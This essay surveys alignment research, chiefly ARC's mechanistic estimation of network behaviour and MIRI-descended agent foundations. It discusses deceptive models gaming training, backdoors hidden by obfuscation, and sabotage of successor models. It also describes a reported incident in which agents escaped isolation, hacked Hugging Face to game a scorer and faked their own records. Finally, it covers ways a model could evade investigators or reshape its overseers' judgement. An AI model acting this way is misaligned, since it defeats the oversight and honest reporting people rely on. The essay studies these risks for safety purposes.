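According to the post, expected utility works well for ideal agents, but there is no reason to expect one elegant theory for limited ones. Different models may suit different aspects of their behaviour. A commenter replied that a theory of limited agents should at least become the ideal theory as the limits disappear, just as the agent in the example behaves like the ideal one when c falls to zero. The author agreed but pointed out that this describes what such a theory would have to look like without showing that one exists.

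They also disagreed about what kind of problem AI safety is. The author saw it as an engineering problem like the Moon landing, where people overcame specific obstacles to reach a specific goal. The commenter thought that safety research had got about as far as the basic rocket equation, and that most of the remaining work was science.

Another commenter had looked through several fields for the missing concepts and found little. This commenter compared the author to a biologist in 1900, who could have pointed to Darwin and felt well informed without knowing how genes regulate one another. The author could not rule this out, since nobody can list the concepts they lack. But the author also argued that even an agent designed on sound theoretical principles would tend to become opaque as it ran and learned. People would then have to read what it had learned, which is a problem about communication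 and not about agency in general. The author concluded that people are confused about AI alignment, and that this is a narrower and more useful claim.

A sound theory of agents would then leave much of ARC's problem in place. The commenter's argument matters too, because nobody can judge which confusions affect safety without some idea of how a powerful system would work. Demski's own research avoids part of the dispute. He studies when one intelligence can justifiably trust another that it can't predict in detail. He applies this question to an AI considering whether to change itself, as in the Löbian obstacle, and to people considering whether to rely on an AI.

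### A new home in 2026

By September 2026 several of MIRI's former researchers were working together again at Resolution, a nonprofit. Jeremy Gillen's *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* lists the team's members as Gillen, Demski, Garrabrant, Sam Eisenstat and Kaarel Hänni. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and from Timaeus, a group that studies how networks learn, founded Resolution to gain more confidence in alignment before anyone trains a superintelligence. It hopes to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. Its largest known source of money is a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker (*Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*).

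Resolution wants to bring together research areas including agent foundations and heuristic arguments. It says a core reason for being a single organisation is that the areas can exchange ideas, and it expects partial success in one to fill gaps left by partial success in another. For example, work on heuristic arguments has produced conjectures that specialists in other parts of complexity theory may be able to settle. Resolution also expects researchers to apply some ideas from these long-term programmes to existing language models.

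Gillen defends agent foundations by arguing that AI developers, unlike most engineers, can't reason precisely about situations they have never seen and design for them. He thinks a theory of minds would let them ask more precise questions about how a superintelligence will behave after it has learned, changed itself and dealt with other agents. He adds a condition to this old argument that theory should come before building. He thinks the work is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and he generally gives a higher priority to delaying or stopping the race towards it. He therefore largely agrees with MIRI about what matters most, and continues the research in case there is time.

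He also hopes that AI will speed up the research, though he doesn't know by how much. In 2014 Soares and Fallenstein had chosen these problems partly because they thought people could not safely hand them over to AI systems. Resolution's founders think theory makes it easier to use AI safely in research, because a proof filters out bad ideas more reliably than many experiments. But a proof helps only once someone has stated the theorem, and a valid proof can still use the wrong definition of an agent. The founders themselves suggest that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and researchers in agent foundations have always struggled most with definitions.

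This theory is still far from applying to real networks. Resolution's founders write that none of the existing nonprofits working on alignment theory, a group that includes ARC and MIRI's successors, has yet affected how developers build the largest models. The self-trust results that Demski and his co-authors sketched in 2025 concern agents that maximize expected utility. Applying them to a trained network would require showing that the network is close enough to such an agent, which training does not guarantee.

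Gillen says the team's current projects include one on concepts, one on trust and legitimacy, and one on better foundations for game theory. The project on concepts is closest to ARC's concerns. ARC's reporter had to match the predictor's variables to a person's idea of a diamond, and ARC found no training method that would reliably make it do so. A theory of when two minds share a concept might define a correct match, even if neither mind is an agent.

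## 2025 to 2026: estimating network behaviour without sampling

In 2025 ARC set a research target that is easier to check than a definition of explanation. Its estimates of a network's average output had to be at least as accurate as those from sampling, for the same amount of computation. By autumn 2026 ARC had met this target for wide networks with random parameters and not too many layers, but not for a trained network with only 432 parameters.

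### The matching sampling principle

ARC calls the conjecture behind this target the matching sampling principle. It concerns an estimator, which is a program that receives a network's parameters, an explanation of the network, and a number ε that sets how accurate the answer must be. Anyone who runs the network on 1/ε² random inputs and averages the outputs gets an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of a single output. For ε = 0.01, that takes 10,000 runs. According to the principle, every architecture (every general design of network) has an estimator, and every setting of the parameters has an explanation not much longer than the parameters themselves, such that the estimator

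- takes no longer than the 1/ε² runs would, up to a constant factor,
- has a squared error no larger than sampling's, and
- is mechanistic, meaning that it derives its answer from the network's inner workings.

ARC noticed that, in its first version, the explanation could simply contain the answer. It therefore splits the input into a context c and a remainder x, and asks for the average over x for a randomly chosen c. If c has 100 bits, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible questions, too many for a short explanation to list all the answers.

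ARC believes the principle because it thinks a surprising average must have a cause, which a good explanation would contain. Suppose a circuit takes 100 bits and outputs 0 or 1. By a simple argument, it should output 1 half the time, but the real figure is 49%. About 10,000 random inputs are enough to notice the difference. Now suppose that only the first 10 bits affect the output. Then only 1,024 cases matter, and by luck the circuit outputs 1 in slightly fewer than half of them. An explanation that identifies the 90 irrelevant bits lets the estimator run all 1,024 cases and get the exact answer. If it has time for only 512, it counts those and assumes an even split in the rest, which is slightly more accurate than 512 random samples. Because of cases like this, ARC claims only to match sampling in general. It expects to do much better on trained networks, which have more structure to exploit.

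A good explanation is useful only if someone can find it. In the version of the principle that matters most for safety, an explaining program runs alongside training and builds the explanation as the network learns, in about the same time as training takes. That would roughly double the compute needed for training, which is well below the tenfold slowdown that Christiano told Yudkowsky in 2018 was almost fatal.

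### What "mechanistic" rules out

ARC has no exact definition of "mechanistic". Its working rule is never to assume that an object will behave on unseen inputs much as it did on seen ones. The rule applies to a network's parts as well as to the whole. If two neurons rise and fall together on 100 random inputs, the rule forbids inferring from this that they do so in general.

ARC illustrates this with the Liouville function λ, which is +1 for a number with an even number of prime factors and −1 for a number with an odd number of them, counting repeats. For example, 6 = 2 × 3 has two, so λ(6) = +1, and 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three, so λ(12) = −1. The task is to estimate the average of λ over all whole numbers up to 2³⁰, or about a billion. Suppose we evaluate λ on 1,000 of them and the results sum to 40. Sampling assumes that the other numbers are like these, and estimates

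40 / 1,000 = 0.04.

A mechanistic estimator starts by presuming that each value is equally likely to be +1 or −1 and that the values are unrelated. The 1,000 known values then reveal nothing about the rest, each of which still contributes 0 to the estimate. The result is

40 / 2³⁰ ≈ 0.00000004.

The mechanistic estimate is probably much better. A thousand coin tosses, scored +1 and −1, typically have a sum about 32 away from zero, so a sum of 40 could easily be chance. If λ behaves like unrelated coin tosses, its average over 2³⁰ numbers is typically about 0.00003 away from zero. The mechanistic estimate is then off by about that much, and the sampling estimate by more than a thousand times as much.

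The estimate depends on the two presumptions. Mathematicians have proved that λ is +1 about half the time. They have not proved that its values are unrelated in the required sense, though this would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, which is also unproved. If this second presumption were false, the estimate could be very inaccurate. ARC claims that someone could then give an argument that corrects it.

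Sampling does better when a function has a strong pattern that nobody has explained. Suppose a function of n bits always outputs 1, but the mechanistic estimator's only argument suggests an average of 0. After checking 100 inputs, the mechanistic estimator returns 100/2ⁿ, which is almost 0 when n is large, while sampling returns the correct average, 1. The mechanistic estimator cannot return 1 until it receives an explanation of why the output is always 1.

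ARC accepts this disadvantage because sampling would treat a deceptive model's good behaviour in tests as representative. A mechanistic estimator counts only the inputs it has checked and whatever the explanation accounts for. Mike Winer, who wrote ARC's 2026 overview from his own point of view, describes the aim as breaking a frightening object into pieces that can't conspire. A single neuron can't be deceptive, but deception could arise from how neurons interact, so the pieces have to be both simple and unrelated to one another.

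### Cumulant propagation

ARC's best-developed mechanistic method is cumulant propagation. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) tests it on multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), one of the simplest kinds of neural network. Each layer of an MLP computes weighted sums of the previous layer's values, then applies a fixed function to each sum. The usual choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The networks in the paper have random, untrained weights. Given the weights of one such network, the method estimates the network's average output over inputs drawn from a bell curve.

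Cumulants are numbers that summarize a probability distribution. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. For two quantities X and Y,

E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y] + κ[X, Y],

where the second-order cumulant κ[X, Y] is their covariance. Setting it to zero gives the presumption of independence. Cumulants of third order and above describe relations among larger groups, and they are all zero for a bell curve. In the earlier example of three signs whose product is always 1, the third-order cumulant is 1, which is why a method that tracked only pairs got the wrong answer.

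Wu and colleagues choose a highest order K to track, and the method then works through the network in order.

1. At the input, every average is 0, every variance is 1, and all the other cumulants are 0.
2. The next layer's weighted sums have cumulants that follow exactly from those of the values they add up. For z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, for instance, the variance is w₁² Var(x₁) + w₂² Var(x₂) + 2w₁w₂ Cov(x₁, x₂).
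3. To get past the ReLU, the method replaces it with a sum of polynomials that fits it well under a bell curve, and drops the terms that matter least. This is where the approximation enters.
4. The method repeats the last two steps for each layer and returns the estimated average of the output.

A tiny network shows where the errors come from. Let x₁ and x₂ be two independent inputs from a bell curve with average 0 and variance 1. Let h₁ = max(x₁, 0) and h₂ = max(x₂, 0), and let the output be max(h₁ − h₂, 0). Each h has an average of 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399 and a variance of about 0.341. So h₁ − h₂ has an average of 0, a variance of 0.682, and a standard deviation of about 0.826. If it followed a bell curve, the average output would be

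0.826 × 0.399 ≈ 0.329.

The true average is about 0.282. The estimate is 17% too high because h₁ − h₂ does not follow a bell curve, since it is exactly 0 a quarter of the time, when both inputs are negative. Including the fourth-order cumulant lowers the estimate to about 0.313. In a network 256 neurons wide, each sum has 256 terms instead of two and is much closer to a bell curve, so the errors are much smaller.

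The obvious version of the method fails even on wide networks. The covariance between two different neurons shrinks as the network gets wider, so dropping small terms does little harm. But a neuron's variance, which is its covariance with itself, does not shrink, so the same shortcut leaves an error that widening the network doesn't remove. Wu and colleagues handle variances separately. When they removed this step, the error stopped falling as width increased.

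Wu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough error, the best version of their method needs about n/ε² steps to reach an average squared error of ε² on a network of width n. Sampling needs about n times as many. The proof covers only polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLU. They estimated the true averages from about 17 billion samples. At width 256, their best methods had around a thousand times less error than sampling with the same number of arithmetic operations for two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times less for four. With eight hidden layers, the most elaborate version started to do worse than sampling. They conjecture that the squared error grows no faster than (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers. With K = 3, going from two layers to eight would multiply that limit by 64.

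These comparisons are based on counts of arithmetic operations. In ARC's current code, operations that add little to the count take up most of the running time. Wu and colleagues expect that better programming could fix this.

The result most relevant to safety is about rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the last step of the network so that it outputs 1 when a value exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, which makes the average output a small probability. Their method used about as much computation as 5,695 random samples. If an event has a probability of about one in 570,000, that many samples have a 99% chance of missing it and giving an estimate of zero. If they do catch it, the estimate is 100 times too high. The mechanistic estimate had a typical error of under 30% at this probability, and it outperformed the alternatives until the events were almost another 100 times rarer.

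Wu and colleagues also trained a small network to imitate a random one, using gradient descent on the estimated error and no samples. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest that the estimates may get worse as soon as the weights are no longer random. This is the main obstacle to using the method on real systems.

### Small trained networks

The dropped cumulants are small when the weights are random, but training can produce weights for which the high-order cumulants are the largest. ARC does not expect cumulant propagation to work in general, even for a network with one hidden layer where only the final weights are trained. For that case, ARC planned to have the explaining program record tables of coefficients during training, which the estimator could use to calculate the average output. In 2025, ARC was still looking for an efficient way to add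 up the resulting series.

ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters that carry out simple tasks. ARC has spent the longest studying the networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC counts a network as explained when somebody has a good mechanistic estimate of its accuracy.

One network in this group has 10 parameters and handles lists of two numbers. Each list is a point in a plane, which the parameters divide into wedges. Within each wedge, a simple formula gives the network's answer. The answer is wrong only in two thin slivers, where the two numbers are almost equal. The width of the slivers gives an error rate of about one in 13,000, which agrees with the measured rate. This took a few calculations, whereas sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs.

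ARC also checks whether such an explanation is complete by adding up the surprise in it. Each yes-or-no fact it relies on, such as the sign of a parameter, adds one bit. For this network the total is about 40 bits, which is plausibly the amount of selection that training needed to find the parameters. By this measure, ARC fully understands the network. However, the method checks every wedge, and the number of wedges grows exponentially with the length of the lists.

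ARC has a 32-parameter network that is right 98.5% of the time on lists of three numbers. The researchers roughly matched the efficiency of sampling by using approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks.

The network for lists of ten numbers has 432 parameters and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC's researchers worked out roughly what 5 of its 16 hidden neurons do. Some track the largest number seen so far, and others track the largest number when one item is left out. Leaving out the largest number lowers the maximum to the second-largest, and the researchers used this idea to build a network by hand that has 22 hidden neurons and is right 99% of the time. But the other 11 neurons of the trained network have dense connections that nobody has explained, and the errors in the approximations for the 5 add up, so the researchers can't derive how often the trained network is right. ARC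 would regard an estimate for this network that matches sampling as a major breakthrough.

A reader commenting on *Returning to ARC* claimed to have calculated the accuracy from the network's weights as 0.953019, exactly equal to the sampled value. The code was private, so others could not check it. The exact match is also odd, because sampling has random error, so an independent calculation would not normally agree to six decimal places unless the sample was enormous.

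AlgZoo's list networks are recurrent, so they apply the same weights to each item in the list. ARC expects recurrent networks to be much harder than MLPs even when the weights are random, because repeated weights make unexpected structure far more likely. The list networks therefore combine two difficulties that ARC has not solved separately.

### A public contest on random networks

In 2026 ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd invited anyone to improve on ARC's estimates for random networks. ARC planned to find good methods for random networks first and then adapt them with each step of training. It said the first part was still incomplete because its methods broke down as depth grew. Contestants could use any method, including sampling, but ARC strongly expected the best possible method to be mechanistic.

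In the first main round, the networks were 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports that the best methods in that round tended to be variations of sampling. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) is an unofficial survey of the contestants' published methods, prepared with the help of a language model. Many of the strongest methods spread their input points evenly instead of drawing them at random. One team improved on ARC's approach and had 48% less error than fourth-order cumulant propagation, with far less computation, but its error was still about eight times that of a well-designed set of sample points on the same networks.

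The survey may not reflect the whole field. It updates *A technique census of Phase 1*, a post that covers only published methods, and the contest's prizes for the best scores gave the leaders a reason to keep their methods secret.

For the second round, the organisers made the networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep, to give methods like cumulant propagation a better chance. The ratio of depth to width fell from 1/8 to 1/64. In September, the one-person team 504aldo reported in *Everything we tried* that it ranked about tenth with third-order cumulant propagation. AIcrowd set the entry deadline for 17 October 2026, and a contestant said the winners would be announced on 15 November.

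The first round shows that ARC's existing method performs worse than sampling on deep random networks. This is weaker evidence against the matching sampling principle, which requires only that some mechanistic method exists. But Wu and colleagues had already listed large depth as an open problem, and entrants in a public contest with $50,000 in prizes did not solve it in that round.

### From watching training to training against the estimate

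ARC's 2026 overview describes how the estimators would fit into a method for aligning a powerful AI:

1. Monitor training, and identify each new piece of structure as it enters the network.
2. Turn that structure into advice, meaning an explanation in a form that an estimator can use.
3. Give the estimator the advice and a description of the inputs the network will receive, and estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure.
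4. Train the network to lower that estimate, until it is acceptably small.

The training would not require anyone to see a catastrophic output, and it could penalize behaviour that would otherwise appear only later, under different conditions.

ARC knows least about turning structure into advice. Winer's best guess is that advice should describe the network in a compressed form. His example is AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. A short program containing the rules, the learning method and the random numbers used in training would reproduce AlphaZero exactly, but only by repeating all of that training. Useful advice might therefore be a series of programs, each longer than the one before but quicker to run. Winer admits these thoughts are half-baked, because ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type. He says continued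 failure to find good examples would be "a huge red flag".

Step 3 also needs a description of real-world inputs, which nobody can deduce from the network. ARC allows sampling here because training optimizes the network to look good to its developers, and perhaps to fool them, but nothing optimizes the real world this way. Suppose a network fails when some measurement exceeds 3, and developers know the measurement follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 but don't know its average. If the true average is 0, the failure rate is 0.135%. With 100 observations, there is an 87% chance that none exceeds 3, in which case counting failures gives an estimated rate of zero. But those observations are enough to estimate the average to within about 0.1, and calculating from the bell curve then typically gives a failure rate between 0.10% and 0.19%. This estimate is only as good as the assumption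 about the bell curve, and people's requests to a chatbot have no such simple form. ARC has spent very little time on how to describe real-world inputs.

### Why the estimator has to watch training

ARC could not simply apply its estimator to a finished network, because the network might have been scrambled with indistinguishability obfuscation, the technique that can hide a backdoor from every efficient defender. Most cryptographers believe that such scrambling is possible, and no practical analysis of a scrambled network's weights could do better than running the network.

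Watching training avoids this because structure is easier to record when it appears than to recover afterwards. Similarly, someone who sees two large primes being multiplied can write them down, but someone who sees only the product may have no practical way to find them.

The same idea is meant to give the estimator the same information as the network. Suppose the network learns that certain chemicals make refrigerators work better but also destroy the ozone layer, and no person knows this. If the explaining program records the fact as the network learns it, the estimator can use it to calculate the probability of catastrophe. Winer says this can loosely be described as training a second model that is honest by design.

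The method depends on the explaining program capturing everything that matters, and nobody has yet built such a program even for a small network that has learned a complicated task.

### Anomaly detection on the back burner

Mechanistic anomaly detection, ARC's proposed test of whether an output looks good for the usual reason, is now an optional part of the plan. Winer writes that nobody has turned the idea into an exact mathematical conjecture and that he can't begin to explain how it would work. He doesn't think anyone else at ARC can either, although many of his colleagues are still optimistic. Most work on the idea has stopped while ARC tries to understand why networks perform well at all.

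This order of work is reasonable, since a test for unusual reasons needs an account of the usual ones. It also means that ARC has set aside its most direct answer to its original question, whether the diamond is safe or the camera merely shows that it is. An estimator can accurately calculate how often the camera will show a diamond, but the figure will also be high if the model has tampered with the camera, so a high figure doesn't establish that the diamond is safe.

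### Christiano's two bets

Christiano returned to lead ARC because he thinks current alignment methods may fail together. Researchers adjust training in the hope that models will generalize well, but capable models may learn to pursue whatever is rewarded in training, however developers adjust it. Researchers also monitor models for malicious behaviour, but monitoring stops working once people can't recognize such behaviour even when someone points it out. He wants a different approach ready in case both methods fail, because he expects that people could delay dangerous AI by only months or years.

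He thinks the root of the problem is that neural networks are incomprehensible, and illustrates this with OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Anyone can measure how many random maths problems from a simple distribution the model solves, but nobody can predict that figure by analysing how the model works. In physics and number theory, by contrast, researchers have almost always explained surprising results eventually.

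ARC is betting that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, and that people can find these explanations with reasonable resources. The first bet is philosophically bold, but Christiano considers it very likely to be true. He puts the chance of the second at less than even. He hopes that explaining a pattern is not much harder than finding it. Mathematicians found and then explained thousands of surprising patterns by hand. Gradient descent finds far more complex patterns, so perhaps it could also find their explanations, if researchers knew how to set up the search.

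AlgZoo is weak evidence against the second bet. Gradient descent found a network that picks out the second-largest of ten numbers, and ARC's researchers have not been able to explain it. But they did most of that work by hand, while Christiano's bet is about an automatic search that nobody has yet built. He said in the comments that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone. If ARC builds such a search and it fails on networks this small, the evidence against the bet will be much stronger.

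Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. Those goals include automatically finding explanations for trained models, including models trained on real-world data, and answering questions that sampling can't. He thinks success would greatly reduce the risk of an AI takeover. Given the low odds, he estimates that ARC's work over the next few years cuts that risk by a couple of percent, for example from 20% to 19.6%. He also thinks that if the plan is going to fail, there is a significant probability that ARC's researchers will find out within 6 to 12 months, by about the middle of 2027, because they are now testing a specific technical claim.

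One reader asked why a model that games its training score could not also learn to game the explanation. Christiano replied that an ordinary score depends only on the model's behaviour in training, which the model can control. A mechanistic score would depend on how the model computes its answers, including what that computation would do in other situations. This is an advantage only if the estimate stays accurate while the model is trained on it, and MIRI's objection to training against a detector is a reason to doubt that.

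### A chess program that stops trying

Another reader asked what ARC's kind of explanation would look like for a chess program. Christiano said the explanation should let people predict how often one program beats another from a given position, using less computation than playing the games. It would be a large mathematical object that no person could read, and it would not teach anyone the rules of chess.

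Suppose that program A normally beats program B in 80% of games, but that A plays badly on purpose whenever B opens with a certain rare sequence of moves. (The numbers are invented.) After that sequence, A wins only 5% of games. If the sequence comes up in one game in 10,000, A's overall win rate is

0.9999 × 80% + 0.0001 × 5% = 79.9925%.

Even 10,000 test games would not reveal such a small difference, because chance alone would shift the result by about 0.4 percentage points. A user with a mechanistic estimator could apply it to the position after the rare sequence and get an estimate of about 5%, without playing any games from there.

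An explanation of why A usually wins has to include the part of its computation that searches for good moves. When A doesn't use that search in the normal way, the usual reason for winning is missing, and the estimated chance of winning falls. The user therefore doesn't need a theory of what it means for a program to try, and Christiano says the word "trying" would not appear anywhere in the estimator's output.

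A position that A can't win would also get a low estimate. To tell the difference, the user could ask how often another program of similar strength would win from there. Developers who only want A to win can skip this step, since they can train against the low estimate in both cases.

Christiano applies the same reasoning to an AI takeover. Users would ask how likely it is that something would look horribly wrong if they investigated an incident, and the estimated probability should rise sharply when a model starts trying to seize control. This fails if the model could take over so cleverly that an investigation would find nothing. Users could then ask what they would find if they shut down every AI and investigated at the most damning moment. Christiano thinks answering questions like this would achieve most of what ARC wants but is still far from bulletproof. Eventually ARC would have to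 define questions about the causes of what people observe, such as whether there is really a diamond behind the picture. He has ideas about how to do this, but says they are far from complete.

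## Five failures described under both accounts

Chess suits ARC's method unusually well. Everyone agrees on what counts as a win, the program plays alone, and its network stays the same from one game to the next. A deployed AI system may have no single aim. It may also train other systems, work beside hundreds of copies of itself, influence the people who judge it, or keep learning. Each of these complicates ARC's estimates in a different way. Theories of agents account for some of them well and others badly.

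### A model with many habits and no goal

A model that helps run an electricity grid might pick up three habits in training. When a sensor stops reporting, it uses the last reading. When nobody answers a warning, it takes the silence as consent. When a command fails, it sends the command again. Each habit is usually useful, and together they serve no goal. But if all three apply during the same instruction, the model overloads a line and cuts the power to a city.

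Say the habits come up on one instruction in 1,000, one in 500 and one in 200. (The example and its numbers are invented.) If they are unrelated, they coincide on

1/1,000 × 1/500 × 1/200 = 1/100,000,000

of instructions. At 100,000 instructions a day, that is one blackout in about three years. Storms, however, knock out sensors, distract staff and break equipment all at once. If one instruction in 1,000 arrives during a storm, and each habit then comes up one time in ten, storms alone make all three coincide on

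1/1,000 × (1/10)³ = 1/1,000,000

of instructions, which is a blackout every ten days.

ARC's method fits this case, and it doesn't require anyone to decide whether the model has goals or what they are. Developers can measure how often storms happen, because a sample of 10,000 instructions from the real grid includes about ten that arrived in a storm. The same sample has only a 1% chance of including a blackout, so the estimator has to work out from the network how often the habits coincide in a storm.

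The calculation would be much harder for a real model. Matolcsi imagines giving ChatGPT ten random words from the dictionary and asks how likely it is to write at least a hundred words that end with "I want to kill you". A story could reach that ending in so many unlikely ways that he doesn't see how anyone could add up their probabilities. ARC's usual standard, that an estimate should be as good as the model's own knowledge, doesn't help here, because the grid model has no information about how often its habits will coincide. Matolcsi points out that rare outbursts may not matter much in a chatbot but could matter a great deal in an AI that runs critical infrastructure or an autonomous military unit.

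A theory of ideal agents is of little help here, because the grid model may not have a utility function. If it ranks speed above cost, cost above safety margins, and safety margins above speed, no single scale can represent its choices, since speed would have to rank above itself. MIRI could reply that its argument concerns systems capable enough to keep pursuing a target when something gets in the way, not systems this inconsistent.

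An agent theorist can still ask whether the habits will stay separate, and in *Returning to ARC*, Christiano describes one way they might not. Models learn from text full of agents who pursue ambitious long-term goals, so training could make a capable model drift towards such a goal. A model with the goal of being used as widely as possible would do whatever made it look aligned in every evaluation. Further training would then reinforce the drift, and might make the model smarter without correcting its goal. An estimate for today's grid model would not cover the model after such a drift.

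### An AI that trains its successor

An AI that writes training code or selects training data for the next model can do great harm without misbehaving in front of a user. In ARC's 2026 overview, the catastrophes Winer wants to estimate include direct risks, such as coups, and indirect ones, such as a model that sabotages the training of a newer model, which then carries out the coup.

Estimating the indirect risk means following a very long computation, in which the first model writes the code, the code trains the second model, and the second model acts. To estimate the risk from 10,000 samples, developers would have to train 10,000 models from scratch. The matching sampling principle implies only an estimator that is no slower than this, but ARC would need one that is thousands of times faster.

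ARC could avoid the long computation by estimating each model's risk separately, with a new explanation for each training run. But the first model may also be running the program that builds the explanation. ARC's method depends on watching training as it happens, because nobody can recover the structure of a scrambled network, and a saboteur in charge of the training might scramble one deliberately. If each model had a 1% chance of corrupting the risk estimate for the next model without anyone noticing, the chance of this happening at least once would be about 10% after ten generations and 40% after fifty.

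MIRI's researchers worked on a version of this problem for years. The Löbian obstacle stopped a proof-based agent from approving any successor that reasoned as it did, and Demski still studies when one intelligence can justifiably trust another. This work gives a reason to expect sabotage. An agent trusts its successor because it expects the successor to serve the same aims. Suppose an agent has an unintended aim, and thinks that aim has a 60% chance of being achieved if its successor shares it and a 5% chance if its successor has the aim the developers intended. By its own standards, the agent should choose the successor that shares its aim. The ability to preserve goals through self-improvement, which MIRI wanted agents to have, would therefore lead a misaligned agent to sabotage.

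Theories of trust between ideal reasoners leave out honest mistakes. A well-meaning model can ruin its successor by mislabelling training examples, and no theorem about trust shows how often that happens. ARC's estimate would count failures from both mistakes and sabotage, and its researchers would not have to tell the two apart.

### Many agents acting together

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days on OpenAI's premises investigating the attack and published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found an unauthorised way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.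 About 700 of these agents took part in the attack. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which began as part of ARC, and Cotra helped write the ELK report.

Many of the agents had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and they cooperated to get a passing score anyway. They believed, wrongly, that an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had reached their answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, 89 in finding solutions or other agents' transcripts, and 21 in helping their peers. AI systems did this classification, and the investigators had no time to check it in detail. Agents often noted that the attack was outside their task, and some had ethical doubts, but this rarely stopped them. In one case an agent refused to take part.

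Christiano thinks that going from a model that hacks Hugging Face for reward to one that would try to take over the US government requires no conceptually surprising change, only the same behaviour in smarter models. A reader of *Returning to ARC* separately asked whether ARC's agenda still works when many agents interact over a long time.

The difficulty for ARC is that the inputs include messages from copies of the model. Winer lets developers sample real-world inputs because nothing has optimized nature to fool people. But training has optimized the network that writes these messages, so sampling them would mean trusting the model again. An estimator would have to treat all the agents and their shared messages as one large computation.

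Testing agents one at a time can badly mislead developers about a group. Say an agent working alone has a 1 in 1,000 chance of setting up a message board. Someone who tests 100 agents separately has a 90% chance of never seeing this happen. If 1,200 agents share a system, the chance that at least one of them does it is

1 − 0.999^1,200 ≈ 70%,

and all the others then meet inputs that no separate test included.

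Small estimation errors also grow as behaviour spreads. If each agent that joins an attack brings in 0.9 others on average, one agent leads to about 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 in total. If each brings in 1.1, the attack may spread until it runs out of agents. An estimator that was wrong by a fifth about a single agent's influence could therefore predict ten attackers instead of a thousand, or the reverse. In the real incident, 533 agents had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, and more than 90% of them soon joined in.

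The default presumption of independence is especially risky when agents are copies of one another. Suppose each of 700 copies has a 1% chance of reporting an attack to a person. The chance that at least one reports it is 99.9% if they decide independently, but 1% if they all decide alike. ARC intends its principle to cover every architecture, which would include a group of networks with a shared message board. But a group of copies applies the same weights many times, and ARC expects repeated weights to make estimates harder.

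MIRI's decision theory is about this kind of dependence. Suppose 100 copies each care only about passing their own task. An experiment would cost the agent that runs it 2 percentage points of its own chance of passing, and would add 0.1 points to the chance of each of the others. Under causal decision theory, every agent declines, because running the experiment costs it 2 points whatever the others do. Under functional decision theory, each agent reasons that all 100 will make the same choice. If they all run the experiment, each one gains

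99 × 0.1 − 2 = 7.9 points,

so they all run it.

The agents did run such experiments, and some ended their own runs early as a result. Wijk and colleagues noticed no free-riding, and very few of the messages were explicit trades. Functional decision theory would predict this for copies, but so would simpler explanations. Some agents thought they had already failed, and one reasoned that its own utility was "maybe already near zero", so it had little to lose by a sacrifice. Others wrote about fairness or the good of the collective, and an agent that cares about the others will help them under any decision theory. Many also joined a shared project without much thought about whether it would help their own task, which looks more like habit than calculation.

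Some of the evidence counts against the idea that the agents decided as one. They had to recruit and pressure each other to take risks, and one that had promised to run an experiment tried to put it off. They sometimes got in the way of each other's work. Some adopted cryptographic signatures after an agent accidentally posted under another's name. They also had different tasks and different amounts of time left, and OpenAI had launched more than one model, so a theory of exact copies applies to them only loosely. A better test would be whether agents help copies of themselves more than they help a different model that needs the same help. Functional decision theory predicts that self-interested agents would favor their copies, but general kindness gives no reason to expect this.

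The incident also bears on MIRI's argument about persistence. The agent that started the main message board passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and more time, which then directed many others, and the project continued after individual agents had stopped. Even if each agent works like a contractor, with no aim that outlasts its job, an aim can last longer in a group like this than any of the agents that hold it. A theory of single agents does not describe that well.

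### An AI that changes its overseers' judgement

Christiano concedes that his test for a takeover attempt, which asks what an investigation would find, fails against a model that leaves nothing to find. Training against the estimate makes this worse. Suppose a model tries to take over in 10% of the situations considered, and investigators would notice half of those attempts. The estimate is 10% × 50% = 5%. Training could lower it to 0.1% by making attempts rarer:

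0.2% × 50% = 0.1%.

It could get the same result by making them harder to notice:

10% × 1% = 0.1%.

The estimator would be accurate in both cases, and the score could not distinguish them.

The Hugging Face investigation shows how much investigators already depend on AI. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. In at least 96 transcripts, the agents under investigation had faked part of the record of their own actions. The fakes the investigators found were small, fairly obvious tests. The agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people, but the investigators could not rule out having missed subtler fakes.

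Christiano's fallback is to ask what people would find if they first shut down every AI. It is meant for an AI that hides evidence, and it helps less against one that has changed how people judge the evidence. Suppose an AI adviser spends a year persuading the managers of a water company to let it make all the important decisions. They then shut it down and read every record. They know exactly what happened and approve of it, although it would have horrified them a year earlier.

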